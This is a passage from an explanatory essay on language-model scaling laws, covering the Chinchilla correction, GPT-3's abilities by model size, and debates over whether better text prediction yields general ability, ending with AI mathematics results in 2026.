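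| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

These losses are for DeepMind's text and vocabulary, so the 2.00 for GPT-3 does not conflict with the 1.73 on OpenAI's own text. GPT-3's penalty for data was four times its penalty for size. Doubling its training text would have lowered the loss by 0.044 nats, compared with only 0.013 for doubling its parameters alone.

The same compute could also have produced a better model. The method with fixed model sizes implies that the best use of GPT-3's compute was to train a model of about 50 billion parameters on a little over a trillion tokens, which would have reached a loss of about 1.96. The 2020 advice implies a model of 300 to 500 billion parameters for the same compute, depending on how many tokens go into each update. GPT-3 was smaller than that, but still more than three times the size of the 50-billion-parameter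 model.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the new rule by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. This was about 190 times the compute of the largest of the nine fixed budgets. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%, and did worse in only four subjects. On LAMBADA, the last-word test that OpenAI had used for GPT-2, it scored 77.4% to Gopher's 74.5%. It also had a lower loss on every part of a large and varied collection of text, although Hoffmann and colleagues cautioned that its much larger training set could have included some of the test text.

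Chinchilla was also much cheaper to run, since the cost of producing each token depends on the number of parameters.

The correction resolves the contradiction in the 2020 paper. That paper predicted a breakdown because it advised letting data grow more slowly than model size, and the breakdown disappears if both grow at the same rate. The correction also makes text much scarcer relative to what training requires. Under the new rule, a model of GPT-3's size needed about 3.7 trillion tokens instead of the 300 billion used to train GPT-3, and a model with a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion.

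### An error in the Chinchilla formula

The formula contained a mistake. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI tried to reproduce the formula. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed the data for 245 of the training runs from a graph in the DeepMind paper. The position of each point gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01.

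The published formula implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind's other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The stated uncertainty was also implausibly small. DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 training runs to estimate the exponent for model size that precisely, and it had fewer than 500.

One of the DeepMind researchers confirmed the cause. The program that fitted the formula had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before finding the best fit. The paper had also rounded one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the formula's penalty for limited data by about 13% for a typical dataset.

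Besiroglu and colleagues' own fit was

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366.

The corrected formula puts the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the other two methods. For GPT-3, it gives a penalty of 0.059 for size and 0.132 for data, so GPT-3 was still trained on too little text for its size, though the shortage was less severe than the original formula suggests. For Chinchilla, the two penalties are nearly equal, at 0.081 and 0.075. The correction therefore strengthens the DeepMind paper's main conclusion, although it changes the numbers in the paper's best-known formula.

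By then other researchers had used those numbers to weigh the cost of training a model against the cost of running it, to estimate the carbon footprint of training, and to argue that language models were running out of text to train on. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling*, a web version of the same study, lists this work.

Other laboratories also found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, one of these laboratories also reported that the best ratio depends on data quality, and that better text needs fewer tokens per parameter. The ratio of twenty tokens per parameter therefore applies to a particular kind of dataset, and a laboratory with different text has to measure the ratio again.

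### Other media and other architectures

Kaplan and colleagues did not know which of their results depended on language. Later in 2020, a largely overlapping group at OpenAI looked for the same pattern elsewhere. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained Transformers to predict images, video, combinations of images and text, and mathematical problems with their solutions. In all four areas, the loss fell smoothly with model size and compute, and followed a power law plus a constant:

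L(x) = L∞ + (x0 / x)^α,

where x is the size or the compute, L∞ is the loss that no amount of scale can remove, and x0 and α are fitted numbers.

When the loss is far above L∞, the constant makes little difference and the curve looks like a pure power law. Close to L∞, the loss levels off. Henighan and colleagues tested whether larger models still learn anything useful at that point. They trained their image models further to name the object in a picture, and larger models kept making fewer errors even where the loss on predicting images had begun to flatten. A small improvement in loss can therefore matter a good deal, so it is risky to conclude from a flattening curve that further scale is pointless.

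The pattern also appears in other architectures. In a standard Transformer, the computation needed to relate tokens to earlier ones grows with the square of the text's length. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models*, tested three designs in which it grows only in proportion to the length. They trained versions with 70 million to 7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens, alongside a standard Transformer. The standard model's loss fell with training compute C as C^−0.080, and the exponents for the other three were between −0.075 and −0.077.

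This agrees with Baidu's 2017 finding that changing the architecture shifts the curve but hardly alters its slope. However, models with equal loss did not have equal abilities. The standard Transformer was clearly better at finding a particular piece of information in a long text. In the easier version of that test, it succeeded about half the time, while the best alternative reached about 30%, and only on shorter texts.

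### Predicting a large run in advance

A scaling law lets a laboratory train small models, fit a curve and predict the loss of a very expensive run before paying for it. According to its technical report of March 2023, OpenAI did this for GPT-4 by fitting a power law plus a constant to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at its early results, OpenAI predicted its final loss on internal company code that was not in the training data. The actual loss was very close to the prediction.

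This was a stricter test than most of the earlier ones because OpenAI made the forecast before it had the result, rather than fitting a curve to existing results, and the forecast covered a ten-thousandfold increase in compute. Outsiders could not repeat the calculation because OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, training data or total compute. The small models used the same methods as the large one, so the curve predicted only what would happen if nothing but scale changed.

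### Where the laws stop working

The laws are fits to a limited range of conditions, and researchers have found several places where they fail or need changes.

Scaling laws predict loss poorly when a model has very little training text for its size. The formula of Kaplan and colleagues fitted poorly for their smallest dataset, which training got through in just 40 updates. Besiroglu and colleagues found five outliers among the DeepMind runs they reconstructed, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some had a loss up to 70% higher than that of models with similar compute. The researchers could not explain this and left the five out of their main fit.

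The laws may also change at high compute budgets. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best model size rose a little more slowly there than a power law predicts, so even the smaller models they recommended may be too large for very big training runs. They had only two comparable models at full scale, Gopher and Chinchilla, and no runs at intermediate scales to check the shape of the curve. Their models also rarely saw the same text twice, so a laboratory that runs short of text and repeats it many times cannot assume that a repeated token lowers loss as much as a new one.

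The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. If millions of people will use a model, it can be cheaper overall to train a smaller one on far more text than the rule recommends, and developers now do this deliberately. A model trained on hundreds of tokens per parameter is not evidence against the scaling laws, because its developers accepted a higher loss than they could have reached with the same training compute in return for lower running costs.

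All of these laws concern pretraining. Reinforcement learning, which became a large part of training later, needs measurements of its own.

### Why the loss follows a power law

Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking its molecules. Physicists later derived the gas law from the behaviour of the molecules. No one had done the same for neural networks, and Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged in their 2020 paper that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws.

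*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, lists spectral tails and effective dimension among the possible mechanisms.

The idea of spectral tails starts from the patterns a model can learn. Some, such as common spellings, help with almost every sentence, and others, such as the rules of an obscure board game, help very rarely. Suppose we rank the patterns by how much each lowers the loss, and the pattern at rank k lowers it by an amount proportional to 1/k^(1+α). If a model has learned the first n patterns, the loss still to be removed is the sum of the remaining contributions, which is roughly proportional to 1/n^α. If the number of patterns a model can learn grows in proportion to its size, this remaining loss follows a power law in size. The overall curve is smooth because it adds up a huge number of small gains, even if the model learns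 each pattern suddenly.

Effective dimension is the number of independent ways the data varies. A simple model might learn by storing examples and treating each new case like the nearest stored one. If the data varies in only one way, like points along a line, doubling the number of examples halves the distance to the nearest one. In d dimensions, halving that distance takes 2^d times as many examples. If the error is proportional to the distance, it therefore falls as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of examples. This is a power law with a small exponent when d is large. Kaplan and colleagues mentioned a similar interpretation, in which the exponent is very roughly the inverse of the number of relevant features in the data.

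Both ideas explain why a power law is a natural result and why improvement is so slow, but they are less useful for prediction. The first assumes that the value of the patterns already follows a power law, and the second requires knowing a dimension that nobody can determine by inspecting a collection of web pages, so researchers still have to measure the exponents by training models.

General mathematical results do not give the exponents either. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that theory for two-layer networks suggests the penalty for limited model size falls as 1/N^0.5, and that the penalty for limited data should fall no faster than 1/D^0.5. They measured exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, well below 0.5, and took this as a reason to look for training methods that make better use of parameters and text.

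In his 2026 monograph, Zhao still warns that a scaling law may summarize what happens without fully explaining what causes it. This matters for any forecast beyond the measured range. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that without a theory, it is difficult to know when the laws can be trusted.

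## What GPT-3 could do, by model size

In May 2020, Brown and colleagues gave the same tests to eight models that differed almost only in size. The tests measured what larger models could do, which a falling loss does not show.

### The eight models and their training text

The models ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and "GPT-3" usually refers to the largest. Their architecture was close to GPT-2's, but they could take in 2,048 tokens at once, twice as many as GPT-2. To save computation, every other layer related each token to only some of the earlier ones.

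Training took 2.6 petaflop/s-days for the smallest model, 268 for the 13-billion-parameter model and 3,640 for GPT-3. Up to 13 billion parameters, each model was at most 2.8 times as large as the one before. GPT-3 was more than 13 times as large as the next-largest model, so a big gain between those two may simply reflect the big increase in scale.

Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplied 60% of the training text. Much of its text is low quality, so OpenAI trained a classifier to recognize documents that resembled better collections, and mostly kept those. Filtering cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. The rest was an enlarged version of GPT-2's web collection (22%), two collections of books (8% each) and English Wikipedia (3%). OpenAI repeated the text it thought best, so training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl pages.

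### Learning a task from the prompt

Brown and colleagues tested the models using in-context learning and did not fine-tune them for any task. Zero-shot prompts contained only an instruction, one-shot prompts added one worked example, and few-shot prompts included as many examples as would fit, usually 10 to 100.

In one test, the researchers put a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word and asked for the original. For example, "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" should give "succession". GPT-3 solved 8% of these puzzles with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. With a hundred examples, the 13-billion-parameter model solved 27% and the smallest model 0.1%.

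Such puzzles are probably rare on the web, and GPT-3 could seldom solve them from an instruction alone, so Brown and colleagues thought it was learning the task from the prompt. They called this meta-learning, or learning to learn, and explained it as a fast process inside a slow one. The slow process is pretraining, which adjusts the parameters. Some passages in the training text repeat a small task several times, as a list of sums does, and a model predicts the later items better if it can pick up the pattern from the earlier ones. Pretraining therefore favours models that can adapt quickly within a single passage. This adaptation is the fast process, and nobody had designed the architecture for it.

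The researchers also gave GPT-3 definitions of invented words and asked it to use them in sentences. When told that to "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, it wrote about a little sister who started doing "crazy farduddles". All five of its sentences were at least plausible, and the researchers had not selected them from a larger set.

Translation must work differently, because a few dozen sentence pairs cannot teach a language, so the examples can only indicate which of the model's existing skills to use. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how much GPT-3 was learning new tasks from the examples rather than recognizing ones it had learned in training, and thought the answer probably varied by task.

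### Scores from the smallest model to the largest

The table gives few-shot scores in percent. TriviaQA is a set of factual questions. The last column shows how often people could tell a model's news articles from real ones, so a lower number means more convincing text.

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Removing symbols | SAT analogies | TriviaQA | Reversing words | Readers' accuracy on news |
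|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 31 | 7 | 0 | 76 |
| 350 million | 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 40 | 16 | 0.1 | 61 |
| 760 million | 4 | 0.3 | 2 | 43 | 27 | 0 | 68 |
| 1.3 billion | 5 | 0.6 | 4 | 41 | 32 | 0.2 | 62 |
| 2.7 billion | 9 | 0.8 | 7 | 48 | 42 | 0.2 | 62 |
| 6.7 billion | 12 | 0.9 | 11 | 52 | 52 | 0.3 | 60 |
| 13 billion | 56 | 8 | 27 | 54 | 58 | 0.4 | 55 |
| 175 billion | 100 | 80 | 67 | 65 | 71 | 0.4 | 52 |

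Factual knowledge grew steadily with size, but addition improved abruptly. The six smallest models could hardly add, the seventh got about half of the two-digit sums right, and GPT-3 got all 2,000 right. GPT-3 also correctly answered 80.2% of three-digit additions, about a quarter of four-digit ones, about 10% of five-digit ones, and 29.2% of two-digit multiplications.

The size of the jump in two-digit addition depends on the prompt. With no examples, the 13-billion-parameter model got 15% right and GPT-3 got 77%. With one example, they got 73% and 99.6%. With fifty examples, the smaller model got about half right, which is worse than with one, so that score partly reflects the prompt.

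The analogy questions came from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. A typical one asks which pair of words has the same relationship as "audacious" and "boldness". GPT-3 answered 65.2% of 374 questions correctly, while college applicants averaged 57% and random guessing would score 20%.

For the news test, about 80 Americans per model read 25 articles of roughly 200 words and tried to tell the real ones, about half, from the fakes. Excluding "I don't know" answers, they were right 52% of the time when the fakes came from GPT-3, compared with 50% for pure guessing and 86% when the fakes came from a deliberately bad model. The result for GPT-3 was also 52% with articles of about 500 words. The test measured whether the text sounded like news, not whether it was true, and the model had no access to the facts behind the headlines.

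GPT-3 also did much better than GPT-2 on tasks OpenAI had used to test the earlier model. GPT-2 had answered 4.1% of Natural Questions correctly, while GPT-3 answered 14.6% with no examples and 29.9% with a few. In translating French into English, GPT-2 had scored 11.5 and GPT-3 scored 39.2 with examples, although GPT-3's training text also contained far more French.

Models fine-tuned on thousands of labelled examples usually still outperformed GPT-3. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task. That was higher than the 69.0 scored by BERT-Large, a fine-tuned model from 2018, but well below the record of 89.0. On TriviaQA, however, GPT-3 beat a fine-tuned system that could look up documents and scored 68.0%.

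### Checks for memorized answers

A model trained on much of the web may have seen the test questions. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17 (0.8%). They found 2 of the 2,000 subtraction problems. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was calculating the answers rather than recalling them.

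This is good evidence for three-digit sums, although the search would have missed sums laid out in tables or columns. The evidence is weaker for two-digit addition, because there are only 10,000 such problems and the researchers did not report searching for them.

For the other tests, OpenAI had tried to remove overlapping passages from the training text. A bug left many of them in, and retraining would have cost too much, so the researchers compared GPT-3's score on each full test with its score on the questions that had no detectable overlap. Most scores barely differed. On LAMBADA, the last-word test, the difference was less than half a point even though much of the test had been in the training text. The researchers marked two results as doubtful. One was on the Winograd test of ambiguous pronouns, because 132 of its 273 items had appeared in the training text. The other was on PIQA,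 a test of everyday physics. They also dropped several of the language modelling tests used on GPT-2, including four based on Wikipedia, because the training text contained most or all of their content.

### What GPT-3 could not do

None of the eight models could reliably reverse the letters of a word. GPT-3 recovered the original from a reversed word, such as "objects" from "stcejbo", in only 0.44% of cases, and some of those successes were palindromes such as "kayak". Tokens explain only part of this failure. GPT-3 receives text in chunks of several letters and has no direct access to the spelling, but it could still restore 38% of words whose letters had been rotated, such as "inevitably" from "lyinevitab".

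GPT-3 was also weak at comparing two pieces of text. In Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The questions were chosen to be difficult for existing models. The smaller models all scored about 33%, the same as guessing, while GPT-3 scored 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2% on the three parts of the test. The record for the third part was 48.3%. In Word-in-Context (WiC), a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than guessing, and several rewordings of the prompt did not help.

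GPT-3 also did badly on some reading tests. On RACE, which uses English exams for Chinese school pupils, it got 46.8% of the high-school questions right, while the best fine-tuned system got 90.0%. On DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic with facts from a passage, it scored 36.5, while the record was 89.1.

Brown and colleagues listed further limits. In long texts, GPT-3 repeated itself, became incoherent and contradicted itself. It had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. It needed far more text than a person reads in a lifetime, was expensive to run, and reproduced prejudices from its training data. The researchers suspected that it had trouble with comparisons partly because it read in only one direction, while other models could use the text on both sides of a word. They also doubted that training a model only to predict text would be enough,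 however large the model.

### The argument over GPT-3

According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper without a blog post or a media campaign, and few researchers showed much interest at first. Wider attention came after OpenAI gave some outsiders access to the model.

Branwen had expected diminishing returns by this point and was surprised that "the scaling curves still are not bending". This claim was mainly about loss, and Brown and colleagues thought even the loss curve might show a slight bend. Branwen also thought that standard benchmarks missed much of what was new in GPT-3, such as its poems and jokes, and that bad prompts and the way text was split into tokens had lowered its scores. Models with trillions of parameters now seemed affordable and worthwhile.

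Branwen estimated by eye that models with around 10 trillion parameters could solve tests such as WinoGrande, a harder version of the Winograd test. This was somewhat optimistic. Between the two largest GPT-3 models, the few-shot score on WinoGrande rose from 70.0% to 77.7%, or about 2 points per doubling in size. At that rate, a model would need roughly 40 trillion parameters to match the human score of 94%.

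The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, responded to the same results in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, complaining that OpenAI had merely repeated GPT-2's lesson with bigger numbers. On SuperGLUE, most of the benefit of examples seemed to come from the first one, and adding more barely raised the score, which didn't look much like learning.

The post also questioned the arithmetic tests. If GPT-3 had learned ordinary addition from its training text, it should need at most a few examples to recognize the task, so it was unclear what a fiftieth example could add. If it instead had a general ability to work out unfamiliar rules from examples, that would be remarkable, but ordinary addition was a poor test of it. In the comments, nostalgebraist proposed a better test using "fake arithmetics", in which familiar symbols have new meanings. A model with the general ability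 should do about as well on these as on real sums.

OpenAI's scores are mixed evidence on whether the models learn a rule from the examples in a prompt or only use them to identify the task. Going from one example to fifty raised GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition from 65.5% to 80.2%, a surprising gain if the examples only identify the task. But the same change lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 15% to 8%, which is hard to explain if it was learning the rule from them. The symbol puzzles are better evidence of learning from the prompt, because the task was unusual and extra examples helped a great deal.

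The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the GPT-2 paper had made a prediction and GPT-3 had confirmed it. Scores on the LAMBADA benchmark support this. Some researchers had taken small gains on LAMBADA as a sign that greater size was no longer the way forward. If scores kept rising by 3.1 points with each doubling in size, the slowest rate among the GPT-2 models, a model of GPT-3's size would score about 84%. GPT-3 scored 76.2% without examples and 86.4% with them. The examples indicated that the answer had to be a single word, a restriction OpenAI had earlier tried to enforce with a filter. Adding examples raised GPT-3's score by 10 points but lowered the smallest model's by about 20, so the ability to use examples had improved with size.

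Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, tested GPT-3's everyday reasoning. They concluded in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), an article for MIT Technology Review, that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". OpenAI had refused them access, so Douglas Summers-Stay ran their prompts. The full record, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020), covers 157 tests. Most prompts appear twice, once with GPT-3 always choosing the most probable token and once with some randomness. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, from about 80 distinct examples.

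These failures show that GPT-3 was unreliable, but not how often it would fail in ordinary use, because Marcus and Davis chose the prompts themselves. An even split of successes and failures also fits poorly with the claim that the model had no idea at all.

The wording of a prompt could also change the outcome. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* tested GPT-3 on some of Marcus's earlier commonsense questions, introducing them as a conversation with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who "answers your questions clearly and correctly". GPT-3 handled all of them well. A program that continues text may give a wrong answer if nothing in the text so far suggests that a correct one will follow, so a failure with one prompt is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability. A success is stronger evidence that the model has the ability if the answer was not in the training text, though a few successes are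 little evidence of reliability.

### How much the scores could settle

Much of the argument in the comments on nostalgebraist's post was about how performance changed with model size. A commenter called dxu listed eight tasks on which performance had stayed flat and then risen sharply, and compared this to a phase change in physics. dxu suggested that the tasks that still looked hopeless might improve just as suddenly in a larger model. Nostalgebraist thought the apparent jumps looked like noise.

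Gains on tests with few questions could easily owe a lot to chance. On CommitmentBank, another test of whether one statement follows from another, accuracy rose from 66% to 82% at the last step, but that version of the test had only 56 questions, so the whole jump comes from nine of them. Two-digit addition had 2,000 problems, and GPT-3 solved 890 more of them than the next largest model. Chance cannot explain that difference, or GPT-3's score on the third part of ANLI, which was more than five standard deviations above guessing. Some of the late gains were therefore real, although they may not have been as sudden as they looked.

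The flat curves were harder to interpret. Nostalgebraist thought GPT-3's approach was unlikely ever to catch up with fine-tuned models on some tests, including WiC. A reader later reported that Matt Brockman had closed half the gap on WiC by rewriting only the prompt. Nostalgebraist later withdrew some of the post's harsher remarks and accepted that it was valuable to know what happened at such a scale, but still thought "meta-learning" was a confusing description.

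By the end of 2020, there was strong evidence that making the same basic design a hundred times larger had improved it at most tasks, but little basis for saying which task would improve next. Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively where the new abilities would appear. The most interesting changes had happened between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, but OpenAI had trained no models between those sizes, so nobody could tell whether three-digit addition had improved gradually or all at once.

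## Why better text prediction was taken to mean general ability

GPT-3's scores showed that a model with a lower loss could do more, but not why, or whether the next fall in loss would help as much. The best-known explanation is what Branwen called the pretraining thesis in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. It holds that people's writing depends on logic, causes, history and the motives of other people, so a program that predicts the writing well enough must somehow model those things.

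### From letters to reasoning

Branwen presented the argument as the history of a single training run. The loss figures, given in bits per character, are only illustrative and come from watching small networks that read text one character at a time.

| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned by then |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing: all 256 values of a byte are equally likely |
| About 5 | How common each letter is, and how often spaces occur |
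| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, plurals and punctuation |
| Just under 3 | Which words occur near each other, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" |
| About 2 | Enough word order for "Jefferson was President after Washington" |
| 1 to 2 | Pronouns and genre, so that a few sentences at a time sound human |
| About 0.7 | Everything a human reader uses to guess what comes next |

The early gains in prediction are large and easy because every line of text contains letters and spaces. Once a model has learned spelling and grammar, most of its remaining errors concern facts and reasoning. It may predict that ice cream in a freezer will "melt", or describe someone as alive and then, ten sentences later, as dead. To remove those errors, the model has to keep track of what is true in the passage.

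Branwen granted that networks first lower the loss by memorizing the text, because a network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take up. But a table of sums needs 810,000 entries to cover every pair of three-digit numbers, and more for longer numbers, while the procedure stays the same size. With enough varied examples, the procedure becomes the more compact way to predict the text.

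### Small gains and large skills

Branwen gives the example "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that has not learned how names relate to pronouns gives "he" and "she" a probability of 0.5 each, so its loss on that word is 1 bit, compared with 0 for a model that gives "she" a probability of 1. The sentence has 73 characters, so learning the skill reduces the average loss by 1/73, or about 0.014 bits per character, although any reader would notice the wrong pronoun.

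In ordinary text the gain is smaller still, because most sentences offer no such choice. If one came up every 150 characters, mastering it would lower the loss by about 0.02 nats per token. Kaplan and colleagues found typical differences of that size between runs that varied only in their random starting values. A laboratory could therefore be unable to tell from the total loss that its model had mastered pronouns. Branwen estimated that errors such as forgetting that someone in a story has died add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character of text, and concluded that the last reductions in loss are the most valuable. Branwen compared this to human lives, in which nearly everyone handles everyday actions well and people differ mainly in a few rare decisions, any one of which can end in prison or death.

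The same arithmetic also counts against the argument. If a skill hardly changes the loss, training puts little pressure on the model to learn it, and a lower loss is poor evidence that the model has learned it.

Branwen found the thesis "logically impeccable", but it had always felt like a magic trick. Theorists already had algorithms, such as the idealized agent AIXI, that in theory solve every problem but would need a computer larger than the universe. Branwen worried that text prediction might be similarly impractical. Logical reasoning might leave such a faint trace in text that a model would need more text than exists to learn it. The necessary models might be impossibly large, or the architecture might be incapable of abstraction. A model might also keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. Branwen had no theoretical answer to these doubts. GPT-3 convinced Branwen because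 it seemed to work, so the case for the thesis rests more on an experiment than on information theory.

### The disputed premise

How much that experiment proved was the subject of *larger language models may disappoint you*, which nostalgebraist drafted in July 2021 and published unfinished that November. The post reconstructs the enthusiasts' argument as four premises:

1. More compute and data will keep lowering the loss without new ideas, so someone will do it.
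2. The loss could fall all the way to the level set by the unpredictability of text itself.
3. A model that had found every pattern in human text would have a large share of all human abilities.
4. Falling loss makes models smarter fast enough to matter.

Nostalgebraist accepted the first three premises but objected to the fourth. Even the third is very strong, since it implies, for example, that a model that cannot write a textbook on an advanced branch of geometry will predict such textbooks less well than it could. The argument matters now if a noticeable gain in intelligence takes ten times the compute, but if it takes 10^100 times, the first three premises can all be true and have no practical consequences. The abilities that people care about might all depend on a final reduction in loss too small to measure.

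The main evidence for the fourth premise was that GPT-3 seemed smarter than GPT-2, but nostalgebraist thought that prompts were a bad way to find out whether it was. A prompt tests both whether the model can work out what the writer wants and whether it can do the task. Larger models get better at both, so a rising score exaggerates how much better they have become at the task itself. Prompts can also hide ability, because a model that imitates human writing must imitate people's mistakes as well. On most tasks, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, which is some 500 times smaller. Either GPT-3 could do far more than the prompts revealed, or the extra size had added very little ability. Nostalgebraist wanted researchers to train language models further, rewarding them for using whatever ability they had, much as researchers who test mice put food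 at the end of the maze.

In the post, nostalgebraist also predicted that larger models would take over routine language work and greatly affect the world, but would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. They would more often produce text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but would remain weak at it compared with their other abilities, and "little will come of it". Their failures would be rarer but no more sensible. The example was a plot summary by GPT-3 in which Dumbledore, the headmaster in the Harry Potter stories, dies and later turns up in the hospital wing. By the time the post appeared, nostalgebraist no longer fully endorsed all of it.

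In a comment on the post, a writer called janus defended the fourth premise. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one bad step ruins it. A model that gets 90% of steps right completes the task about 0.003% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. Even if scale only makes existing abilities more reliable, it can make a useless system useful. janus had also asked GPT-3 to sort lists of five whole numbers. It got 28% right when the request was in plain English and 76% when the prompt looked like Python documentation, although neither prompt explained how to sort. GPT-3 evidently had a method for sorting but often didn't use it when given the plain request, which supports nostalgebraist's complaint about prompts.

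### Form without meaning

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller disputed the third premise. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), they argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They defined meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to convey, which usually concerns something outside language.

In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies tend to follow which messages, and eventually starts answering in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. But when the other person reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot devise a useful answer, because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

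The thought experiment supports two claims. The first is that meaning requires a certain relation to the world. No test score could overturn this claim, since a system could answer perfectly and still lack that relation. The second is a prediction that a text predictor will fail in new situations. Whether it fails depends on how much its training text contains. The octopus overheard two people, while GPT-3's training text included many accounts of bears, sticks and improvised tools. A model could combine these accounts without having seen any of the objects. How far such combination can go is a question for experiments, and nostalgebraist's fourth premise raises the same question.

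### People play the prediction game

The last row of Branwen's table sets human performance, 0.7 bits per character, as the target. This is near the bottom of the range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character that Claude Shannon estimated in 1951, after asking people to guess upcoming characters. But GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats per token is about 2.5 bits per token, or 0.58 bits per character if a token averages 4.3 characters. By that rough conversion, GPT-3 had already beaten the target.

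In a footnote, Branwen wrote that GPT-3's error is hard to compare with a person's, and guessed that it was twice as high. On the fitted curve, closing that gap would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. The guess puts the human level at half of GPT-3's loss, or about 0.29 bits per character, which differs from the essay's other estimate by more than a factor of two.

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, asked sixty people to guess the most likely next token in random passages from the web, showing them the right one after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same text, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice made little difference, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about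 five hours, scored between 26% and 32%. People's unfamiliarity with how text is divided into tokens may explain part of the gap, which shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words.

People's loss is harder to measure than their best guesses, because nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities. A second experiment therefore estimated it from comparisons. If h(x) is the probability a person gives to token x, the probability of the true token y is

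h(y) = 1 / Σ [h(x) / h(y)],

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Shlegeris and colleagues showed 54 people the true token beside one produced by the smallest GPT-2 model and asked how likely each was to be the real one. Each answer gives one ratio in the sum, and a sample of likely alternatives gives an estimate of the rest. People came out worse than the smallest GPT-2. This result is less secure than the first. It covers only 120 passages, participants could choose from just 11 probabilities, and some found the scoring hard to understand, so part of their high loss probably reflects trouble with stating probabilities.

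Together, the experiments make human performance at prediction hard to use as a threshold for general ability. The smallest GPT-2 wrote much worse than a person but still predicted better, because the two tasks differ. A writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, including rare names and habits of style that no reader would use to judge whether a text makes sense. A model can therefore reach a lower average prediction error than people through many small advantages, while still making the mistakes about freezers and dead characters that matter to the argument.

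This does not refute the claim that perfect prediction would require understanding. Branwen also stated a stricter condition, that the model predict *every* string as well as a person could, and average loss over web text cannot show whether a model meets it. But nobody can tell from a loss curve when a model becomes as capable as a person.

### Proofs and simple questions in 2026

Mathematics provides the clearest test of nostalgebraist's prediction about abstract reasoning, because a proof either works or does not, however well it reads. In July 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomials that had been open since 1939, and mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying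 the mathocalypse*, called it arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics and described the leading systems as superhuman at solving such problems. The formal version of the proof, written so that a computer can check it, runs to 17 million lines, according to Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*

On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 63% of these were full solutions and only 21% were counterexamples, so most were general arguments. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognized a favourite technique from Sauer's own papers in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and called both solutions "deeply creative".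 The AI used a technique that people had developed, but found on its own that it applied to both problems.

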